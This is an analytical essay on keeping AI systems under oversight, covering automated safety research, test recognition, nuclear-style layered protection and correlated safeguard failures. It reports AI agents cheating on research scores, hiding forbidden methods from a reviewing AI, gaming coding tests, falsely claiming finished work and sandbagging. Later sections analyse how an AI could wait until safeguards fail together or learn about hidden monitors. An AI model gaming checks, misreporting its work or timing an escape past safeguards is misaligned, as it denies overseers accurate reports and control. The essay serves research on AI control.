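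Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI becomes useful enough to make a real difference to safety before it becomes too capable for its overseers to restrain. Christiano's view implies that it does, which leaves a range of capability in which AIs are both useful and containable. Yudkowsky thinks AIs become that useful only after overseers can no longer restrain them. Better safeguards raise the highest level of capability that overseers can restrain, and giving AIs jobs whose results are easy to check lowers the level at which they become useful.

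A window also has to last long enough for people to use it. If it were 10 points wide on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models kept gaining about 15 points a year, the leading developer would pass through it in eight months. Christiano told Filan that he expected one to five years between AIs that double human productivity and AIs that make human labor obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap would be only a month. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes the related worry that developers may find it hard to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people.

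### AI agents as safety researchers

By 2026, researchers could test part of Christiano's prediction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments about which answers were right. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. If the weaker model is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model reaches about 65%, and a score of 0.97 means it reaches about 79%.

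Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a full-sized Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to cheat. On math problems, for instance, they found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without learning anything from the weak model.

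*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later covered a wider range of safety problems. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful instructions. Their best methods reduced all ten, even on tests the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had also proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on those seven the agents did better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours and a single try, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 tries.

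They also tried a case closer to Christiano's chain, in which the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought it to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for Anthropic's fully trained release. This is good evidence that a weaker AI can help train a stronger one, but the capability gap between the two was tiny. They scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. The early version had also already received some alignment-related training.

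About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most of those agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to hide forbidden methods from the AI that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues caught these cases but noted that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Both experiments used problems with a clear score, which the most important safety questions don't have. Nobody can safely find out whether a powerful new AI has hidden aims by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, therefore argued that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous AI even if the research agents had no hidden aims. Developers train agents partly on human approval. Where human judgment is systematically wrong, that training favors mistakes people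 don't notice. In other sciences, researchers can correct such mistakes through later experiments, but here the correction might come only after the AI's release.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument limits Christiano's claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Checking may be easier for code or a mathematical proof, but experts disagree on the judgments needed to decide whether a collection of imperfect tests shows that the next model is safe. Current models also misreport easier work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

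The 2026 results contradict the strong version of "safe but useless", since AIs that people can still supervise have already done useful safety research on scorable problems. The results don't show that this research will be enough. Restraints can stop an AI from stealing data, but they can't make its safety advice correct, so people must still decide which of its results to believe. Supporters of the goals-not-restraints doctrine must do the same if they need AI's help to get an AI's goals right.

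### Why the gap is hard to measure

Overseers can keep an AI inside the window only if they know how capable it is. A good test result shows that a model can do something, but a bad one may mean that it can't, that the testers gave it poor instructions, or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

Sandbagging is easier for a model that can recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. This doesn't mean that models usually consider whether they are being tested, or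 behave differently when they do. The ability was also hard to measure, because questions that worked well for one model could be almost useless for another.

Test recognition already affects how people judge new models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation. It also describes OpenAI research in which training against scheming reduced covert behavior but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Rerunning an AI also provides much less evidence if it recognizes the situation, because it can behave well every time.

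Christiano expected less sandbagging than Yudkowsky feared, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and this training works against any AI that hides its ability to do them. Long-term hiding is therefore unlikely for skills that developers reward, such as programming. The argument is weaker for skills they rarely train, such as avoiding a monitor.

A modest error in measuring the capability gap can greatly change the overseers' estimated chance of winning. If they estimate that an AI is 200 Elo points ahead of them at some contest, give or take 100, their chance of winning is between 15% and 36%. A general score can be even more misleading, because abilities are uneven. In Engels and colleagues' games, models with higher general ability were much better at planting backdoors but hardly better at finding them. Two models with the same average score could therefore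 need very different restraints, so overseers have to test separately for the skills an AI would use against them.

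## Layered protection in engineering and its application to AI

Engineers who run dangerous machinery also have to contain things they don't fully understand. Since the 1960s the nuclear industry has done this through defense in depth, or layered protection. Critics of the goals-not-restraints doctrine want AI developers to do the same. The engineering texts partly support these critics, but much in them also favors the doctrine.

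### One fault in a nuclear plant

The standard account of layered protection is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers hold in the radioactive material: the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment building. Five levels of equipment and procedures protect these barriers, and each level takes over if the one before it fails.

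1. *Prevention.* Designers choose a suitable material and make the pipe stronger than normal operation requires. Trained staff maintain it and replace parts before they wear out. Suppose the pipe wall gets thinner anyway.
2. *Control of abnormal operation.* Regular inspections should reveal the thinning. If the pipe starts to leak, instruments show the change in the control room, and automatic systems correct small deviations in pressure or coolant level. The staff then bring the plant back to normal or shut it down for repairs.
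3. *Control of accidents the designers planned for.* If everyone misses the leak and the pipe breaks, a protection system starts the emergency cooling. The plant has more cooling equipment than it needs, in separate places and of different kinds, so that one fire or design mistake won't disable all of it. The cooling circuit is now open, but the containment building still holds what escapes from it.
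4. *Control of severe accidents.* If all the emergency cooling fails, the core usually heats up slowly enough for the staff to try to restore it or to improvise. They might feed the steam generators with any fresh water they can find. They also try to keep the containment building intact, for example by releasing pressure through filters.
5. *Emergency response outside the plant.* If a lot of radioactive material gets out, the authorities measure it, tell people to take shelter or leave, and control the food supply.

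The IAEA group gave prevention priority because keeping a plant in a well-understood state is generally more effective and predictable than limiting the damage later, when conditions are abnormal and equipment tends to perform worse. It also wrote that operators may not use accident management to excuse design faults. Yudkowsky's view that nobody should plan to rely on the containment shell therefore matches ordinary nuclear practice.

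According to the same text, however, having several levels does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing. Applied to AI, this rule is stricter than treating restraints as a backup. A company that followed it would need good evidence about its system's motivation as well as working restraints, and would have to stop if it had only one of the two.

The levels are also supposed to be independent, but for some faults that isn't possible. If the steel vessel around the reactor core burst, the later levels might not be enough. Engineers therefore take extra precautions against a burst through the choice of materials, wider safety margins and regular inspection. A vastly superhuman AI that turned against its makers might be a failure of this kind. If so, following nuclear practice would also mean putting most of the effort into prevention, as the doctrine recommends.

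Early versions of defence in depth had three levels, and engineers extended them to five after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017), a paper from the French power company EDF, argues that even the 2011 Fukushima accidents confirmed the merits of the approach, though EDF runs reactors and so has an interest in that conclusion. The industry could learn from each disaster because the world survived it, and defenders of the doctrine deny that AI developers can count on surviving theirs.

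### Why layers have holes

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared layers of defense with slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, which are mistakes and broken rules by people in direct contact with the system. The operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Other holes come from latent conditions, such as an understaffed control room or an alarm that nobody trusts. Designers and managers create these conditions, often years earlier. People can find and fix them before an accident, but it is hard to foresee exactly which mistake an operator will make.

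Reason thought managers should accept that people make mistakes and should change the conditions they work in. He was arguing against a tradition that blames accidents on careless or badly motivated people and responds with discipline and retraining. The critics argue similarly that even if nobody knows how to make an AI reliably good, developers can still arrange its surroundings so that its failures do little damage.

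The similarity is limited because most of the people Reason wrote about meant well. He noted that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were judged blameless. He admired organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, where experts on the spot take over in an emergency. The experts can do this safely only because everyone understands and shares the same goals. Reason's approach therefore assumes much of the good motivation that the doctrine is meant to secure.

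### Four strategies for machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, a January 2016 paper by IBM researcher Kush Varshney, applied four general safety strategies to machine learning. Varshney defined safety as reducing both risk, when the odds of harmful events are known, and uncertainty, when they are not.

| Strategy | Example from engineering | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
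| Inherently safe design | Keeping hydrogen out of an airship | Using models that people can interpret, and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Making a part stronger than its expected load requires | Choosing a model by how badly it might do under uncertain conditions |
| Safe fail | Electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers | Letting the model decline a doubtful case and pass it to a person |
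| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, warning signs | Software that guides inexperienced users, and open code and data that outsiders can audit |

Safety reserves are the most mathematical of the four. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error. Varshney proposed minimizing the largest shortfall instead:

max over *θ* of [*R*(*h*, *θ*) − *R*\*(*θ*)].

Here *θ* is the unknown condition, *R*(*h*, *θ*) is the expected error of model *h* in that condition, and *R*\*(*θ*) is the error of the best possible model. Suppose the best possible pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians in sunshine and 4% in fog. Model A misses 2% in sunshine and 12% in fog, and Model B misses 3% and 6%. If one day in ten is foggy, A has the lower average error, 3.0% against 3.3%. But A's error in fog is 8 percentage points above the best possible, while B's is 2 points above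 it in both conditions. B is therefore the better choice under Varshney's rule, which doesn't require knowing how often fog occurs.

Safe fail has a weakness in machine learning because a model's confidence is unreliable in cases unlike its training data. Varshney therefore recommended that a person always examine rare combinations, however confident the model is.

The engineering principle most relevant to the doctrine is inherently safe design, which Varshney defined as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen can't have a hydrogen fire, while one that carries hydrogen and equipment to stop it igniting is only as safe as that equipment. An AI with no wish to do harm would be like the airship without hydrogen. Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard if they can, so the doctrine's ranking of goals above restraints is close to ordinary engineering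 practice.

Developers can exclude a hazard without changing an AI's motivation. A translation program that never learned to break into computers doesn't pose that danger, whatever its goals. It is also doubtful that today's methods of shaping motivation count as inherently safe design. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) argues that explaining and repairing an opaque model afterwards does not count, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. Developers who train a language model on a huge amount of text and then train it to behave well are in a similar position, because they can't confirm that they removed the hazard rather than just making it less visible.

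*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied Varshney's scheme to self-driving cars. It judged inherently safe AI to be far off and concentrated on safe fail and safety margins. Critics of the doctrine can likewise agree that removing the hazard would be best, and work on barriers while nobody knows how to remove it.

### Alignment as one layer among several

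Varshney wrote about models that make predictions. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) extended the layered approach to systems that might pursue goals. A drawing in the paper shows four areas of AI safety research as slices of Swiss cheese, which stand for imperfect layers of protection. Robustness helps a system withstand attacks and unusual events, monitoring finds dangers, alignment gives the system good objectives, and systemic safety protects its surroundings, for example against hackers.

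Alignment is one of four layers of protection in this model. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that an AI with good objectives could still go wrong in an unprecedented situation, or criminals could take over the software it runs on. They also thought an AI with bad objectives could be unsafe even without these problems, so developers need all four layers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, expressed the same idea as risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A chemical company can reduce its risk by using less dangerous chemicals, building its plant far from towns and giving workers protective clothing. For AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, so the equation can't be used to calculate a risk, but it gives a reason why someone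 might work on restraints and motivation together. Hendrycks and Mazeika also divided the product by people's ability to cope with an accident, and noted that this ability might be zero after people lost control of a powerful AI. The risk would then have no upper limit, which restates the doctrine's premise that failure is final.

Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that older safety methods might not work for machine learning. Engineers can test and replace the parts of a power plant separately, but a neural network isn't clearly divided into parts, and it may acquire abilities that nobody planned. Some of these abilities could defeat monitoring. In one experiment, simple digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being observed and "play dead", then behaved differently when observation ended. Volkswagen similarly built cars that evaded emissions monitors.

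Layered protection has since become a common recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to fighting infectious diseases, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together greatly reduce infection, although none always works. Some of the layers the report proposes for AI are outside the AI itself.

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued that AI safety, like computer security, will need many defenses rather than a single brilliant idea. He added that even a good idea takes years to put into use. Experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020. He also said that AI developers don't have the 50 years that aviation needed to cut its death rate about a hundredfold.

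Barak ranked detection above prevention and quoted a colleague who said that an alarm protects a house better than a lock. Someone who wants dangerous help from an AI has to get past its refusals only once but has to escape detection on every attempt. If investigators catch each request with an independent chance of one in 20, a person who needs 50 requests has about an 8% chance of staying unnoticed.

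He argued that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He gave the example of North Korea, whose weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but which is poor and isolated today. One commenter objected that superintelligent AIs could invent many deadly technologies within a few years, and that defenders would have to stop every one. They might be unable to stop some, just as no one could have stopped an approaching asteroid in 1825. Another commenter expected most powerful AIs to be so alike that if alignment failed in one, it would fail in the others for the same reason.

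Barak did not think restraints could replace alignment, which he defined as an AI reliably following written rules, and their spirit where the rules are unclear. His hope of keeping a few hostile AIs in check depends on most other AIs following the rules.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of the view that people can keep control of AI without first aligning it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI like a separate species.

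They list many means of control, most of them from older fields:

- Safety engineering provides audits, real-time monitoring, backup components, fail-safes, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold.
- Computer security provides the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires.
- Other parts of computer science provide mathematical proofs that code meets its specification, and designs that let people undo what a system has done.
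- AI safety research provides models that judge proposed actions, systems that refer risky decisions to people, and simpler, more reliable AIs that supervise more capable ones.

An organization can use most of these protections without knowing an AI's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that alignment does little against misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether the customer will use it for marketing or fraud, so other defenses, such as email filters, have to deal with the fraud.

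Their confidence rests on the view that AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods from their development into products and the spread of those products, and emphasizes the large gap between models and useful products. The essay predicts that the whole process will take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give organizations time to learn how to control each generation of systems. It also argues that an AI would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Bostrom argued, however, that an AI that can plan might behave well during such a trial to gain trust.

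Narayanan and Kapoor's other premise is that AIs probably won't greatly outperform people who have AI tools of their own, even at forecasting or persuasion. They accept that building a vastly superior mind and trying to keep it in a box would be frightening, but they don't expect developers to face that situation. They therefore disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about how large the capability gap will be, and much less about how well a box would work if the gap were enormous.

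Critics challenge both premises. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but allows that the essay's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

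In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay, explaining that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Later that year they wrote an article with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until developers built a strong form of AGI, that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that alignment remained unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control is therefore strongest for systems weaker than such an AGI. The measures on their list are useful even if AI spreads quickly, but whether they are sufficient depends on the pace and on the size of the gap. Companies already sell agents that take many steps without approval, so organizations may have less time to learn than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

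### Accidents without a broken barrier

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raises a different objection to layered protection, drawn from the systems approach to safety engineering. She argues that many accidents happen although every component works as intended. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded, their sensors probably sent a brief signal that the software treated as touchdown, shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both behaved as their designers expected, but nobody had thought through how they would work together.

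Leveson treats safety as a matter of control throughout an organization. Regulators set limits for managers, managers for operators, and operators for machines, and each needs accurate information about the level below. Hendrycks and Mazeika applied this view to AI, writing that safety emerges from many interacting factors, such as budgets, competition and how often operators ignore alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices to keep up with a competitor, and two crashes killed 346 people.

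Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied Leveson's lessons to AI in a 2022 chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that developers can't make AI safe through choices about the model alone, and that they also have to analyze where people will use it, whom it will affect and which institutions surround it.

A hypothetical case illustrates what purely technical layers can miss. A company instructs an AI agent to delete outdated customer records. A monitor raises no alarm because it checks only whether data leaves the company. An employee who approves 200 requests a day sees no alarm and assumes the request is safe. The backup system then copies the deletion, and the company loses records it needed, even though every safeguard worked as specified. Adding another monitor might make things worse if its false alarms led the employee to approve requests even faster.

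The example also counts against the doctrine. The agent was trying to do what it was told, and even with better motives it would not have known which records the company still needed. Yudkowsky himself had argued against Christiano that a system made of well-motivated parts can still do something that none of them intended.

### Opponents who look for gaps

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in the slices line up by accident, but an intelligent opponent can look for a path through them, wait for one to open or make one. A corroded pipe in a reactor might happen to break while the emergency pumps are under repair. An AI that wanted to escape could wait until a safeguard was under repair, or persuade an operator to switch off an alarm. Hendrycks and Mazeika accordingly call a hazard a threat if it includes an intention to exploit a weakness.

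Nuclear engineers also work from a list of possible accidents, each of which represents a group of similar ones. Even an incomplete list can protect well against natural causes, because these don't target the cases that engineers left out. An opponent would look for those cases, as in Yudkowsky's argument from search. Reactor staff also usually have time to respond, because a core takes a while to overheat, but an AI agent may do its damage within minutes unless its overseers slow it down.

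Defenders of layered protection can answer that security engineers have long dealt with intelligent opponents, including at nuclear plants, which have to stop thieves and saboteurs as well as accidents. But layers work differently in nuclear security. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* explains that fences, doors and sensors are not independent. They all help detect or delay an intruder, and they need somebody to respond.

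The timing of detection is therefore crucial. Suppose an intruder needs one minute to cut through a fence, three to force a door and six to open a vault, and the guards arrive eight minutes after an alarm. If a sensor detects the intruder just after the fence is cut, the guards arrive with a minute to spare. If the only sensor is just inside the door, they arrive two minutes late, although the barriers are the same. AI monitoring can also detect an attack too late. If reviewers read an agent's records the next morning, they can learn from an attack that took 17 minutes but can't stop it.

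Security engineers also try to make attacks harder. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this even against very powerful future AIs, because every weakness that defenders remove adds to the effort an attack takes and may discourage it. The method does not require a perfect barrier, but it discourages only opponents with something to lose, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may have very little to lose.

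The reply from security engineering has two limits. First, security engineers usually design against an attacker of stated strength. Nuclear regulators, for instance, specify roughly what kind of armed attack a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and nobody expects the guards to stop an army. Second, the experience behind these methods comes from defending against humans, who are not much smarter than the defenders and usually fear punishment. That experience is good evidence that layers can hold against a roughly human-level system, but much weaker evidence about an AI far beyond that level.

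Such an AI may also be more like an employee than a burglar. If it writes the company's software, it may know how the safeguards work and even maintain some of them. Banks, which face a similar problem with human staff, limit what each employee can access and require two people to approve large payments, but they also hire carefully.

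## When several safeguards fail together

Layers of protection help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. An AI that maintains its company's safeguards might disable several of them at once, but ordinary faults can do this too. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the reliability engineers Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors that share one tap, the small opening through which they measure pressure. If solids plug the tap, both sensors fail, so the second sensor gives no protection against this fault.

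### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a harmful action does damage only if every layer fails to stop it. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all fail with probability *pⁿ*. Three layers that each miss one harmful action in ten would together miss only one in 1,000, since 0.1³ = 0.001. (It is easy to write (1 − *p*)ⁿ here by mistake. That is the probability that every layer works, which is 0.729 in this case, but people are safe as long as any one layer works.)

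Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each layer's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the layers at once, and the rest come from causes that affect each layer separately. The probability that every layer fails is then roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 3 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and separate causes contribute 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.011, roughly 11 times the 0.001 expected from independent layers.

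| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 1% | All fail, if β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

Adding layers reduces only the term with the exponent and leaves β*p* unchanged. When β is 10%, a second layer cuts the risk from 10% to 1.8%, but going from three layers to ten hardly changes it. To get much below 1%, developers have to make the individual layers more reliable or remove shared causes of failure.

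The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every layer. A risk assessment handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also lists more detailed models that allow for causes that disable only some layers. β is also hard to estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in an international safety standard that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals, such as valves, but they report criticism that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Engineers lack good failure records even for ordinary software, and nobody has a long record of AI safeguards failing together. If the layers are all copies of one model, β could be far above 10%, as with Drexler's critics that always decide alike.

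### Training methods with the same weaknesses

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026, first posted in 2025), Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn examine how far methods of making AI safe share weaknesses. They begin by comparing one method that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the probability stays at 10%. Under the beta-factor model, the ten methods are only as safe as the single better one if just 10% of each method's failures come from a cause that makes all ten fail (β = 10%).

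Dung and Mai then compared seven methods with seven failure modes, which they define as conditions under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

- *Cost:* developers may be unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that the method requires.
- *Capability:* AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception:* AIs start pretending to share human goals early in their development.
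- *Collusion:* AIs cooperate to undermine the method.
- *Spillover:* training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. (Researchers call this emergent misalignment.)
- *Checking:* judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- *Generalization:* good behavior learned in training turns into something dangerous in new situations.

Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train language models: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, and on a weaker model's judgments. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains things and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. The other two are debate between AIs and iterated amplification, the basis of Christiano's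 chain of models. In the table, "prone" means that the method has the failure mode.

| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | no | prone | prone | no | prone | prone | prone |
| AI ratings | no | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Weaker model's judgments | no | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone |
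| Debate | unclear | prone | no | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Representation engineering | no | no | prone | no | no | no | prone |
| Scientist AI | prone | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | prone | no | no | no | no | no | prone |

Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and training on a weaker model's judgments share almost all their failure modes. The last two have the same six, and the first has all of these except collusion. A developer who combines the three therefore gets much less protection than the number of methods suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because generalization is the only failure mode they definitely share, according to the table. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though they know of no leading general-purpose model trained through debate.

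Dung and Mai's table shows iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but their text says that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. Their 2025 version has the same mismatch. Correcting the table to match the text would raise the method's total from two failure modes to four and undercut their claim that it is one of the two methods with the fewest, since representation engineering has only two. They also leave Scientist AI's vulnerability to greater capability unclear in the table but call it a failure mode in the text. Correcting these entries doesn't affect the pattern among the cheap methods.

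Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. They chose the methods and failure modes as examples, and filled in the table by reasoning about each case, not by experiment. The table records only whether a method has a failure mode, so nobody can calculate β from it. Two methods might share a failure mode that rarely matters, or share only one of the seven failure modes and still fail together because of it.

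Dung and Mai's study covers only training and design, not monitoring, adversarial testing and the other measures that limit the harm a badly aligned system can do. So the results don't show that every possible layer has the same weaknesses, and they call the omitted measures promising partly because they are so different from the techniques studied. An AI without a network connection, for instance, has the same difficulty getting online whether it is honest or deceptive. This is a good argument for using restraints as well as training. But restraints share at least two of the listed weaknesses, since developers may refuse to pay for them and a much more capable AI may find a way around them.

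### An AI that chooses its moment

The formulas so far treat failures as accidents. Suppose an AI is trying to get past three independent layers, each of which is down one-tenth of the time. If the AI acts at a random moment, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. If it can see which layers are working, it can wait until all three are down. Over 1,000 separate occasions, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding such a moment, and it takes no risk until then. The layers still fail independently, but the AI acts only when the holes in Reason's slices line up.

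An AI's capability can also be a common cause of failure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI is about as capable as its overseers think, and that each of the three layers then fails 2% of the time. There is a 10% chance that it is far more capable, and each layer then fails 82% of the time. On average, each layer still fails 10% of the time. But the probability that all three fail is about 5.5%, or 55 times the figure for independent layers, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the overseers have underestimated the AI. Even ten layers would leave a risk of about 1.4%. Proponents of the doctrine distrust restraints because their failures can be correlated in this way.

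Supporters of layered protection reply that an AI doesn't know exactly what defenses it faces, and may set off an alarm if it tries to find out. In the example with three layers, suppose the AI knows about only two. It can wait until both of those fail at once, which happens on about one occasion in 100, but the hidden layer will still stop it nine times out of ten. An AI that merely suspects a hidden layer may decide the attempt isn't worth the risk.

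Limits on an AI's memory, computing power or running time also make the search less effective, because they give it fewer chances to get past the other layers. Cutting its occasions to act from 1,000 to 100 lowers its chance of finding all three layers out of action at the same time from about 63% to 10%.

This is a good reply when the AI is roughly human-level and its overseers can keep a secret. Secrecy will often be difficult, since an AI can learn about many safeguards from its training text or its work. Once a hidden layer has caught an AI, later versions may learn about that layer. A much more capable AI might work out what defenses its overseers would probably use without looking for them. Overseers can change some safeguards from time to time so that knowledge of old ones is less useful, though each change may introduce new mistakes.

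### When extra guards make things worse

Even without an AI looking for gaps, more protection can make people less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) identified three ways in which adding guards could backfire. Later that year, in *With safety and security, more can be less*, the cognitive scientist and design writer Don Norman (2004) illustrated the same problems with examples from other fields.

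- *Common errors.* The DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three. A guard can also be a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of secretly working for terrorists, a force of 20 has about an 18% chance of including at least one.
- *Shirking.* People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it.
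- *Overcompensation.* People who feel safer take more risks. Norman's example is that drivers go faster once their cars have seat belts.

Norman added that safety measures fail when they interfere with work. The most dedicated employees may be the ones who prop open a locked door or write down a long password, because they want to finish the job.

All of this can happen with AI. A reviewer may only skim an agent's code because two AI monitors have already approved it. A company may also give a monitored agent access that it would never give an unmonitored one. If the monitor stops 80% of harmful actions, but the company now uses the agent for work where each one that gets through does ten times as much damage, the expected damage doubles (0.2 × 10 = 2).

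Extra guards make a site less secure only if these effects are strong enough. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76%, and six stop none.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed how much this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. Protection then rose to about 92% with five guards and declined slowly after that. When he multiplied by 0.95, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there well beyond 15 guards. No public data showed which version was closest to the truth, so Bunn regarded Sagan's argument as a warning rather than a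 reason to stop adding guards. He proposed collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

Bunn also pointed out that a larger guard force can protect itself better against traitors. It has enough people to require that two be present for any critical task. One traitor among five guards who face three attackers is a serious problem, while one among 20 probably makes little difference. Larger numbers help guards because they can outnumber the attackers, but they help AI monitors less if a single monitor can switch off the others.

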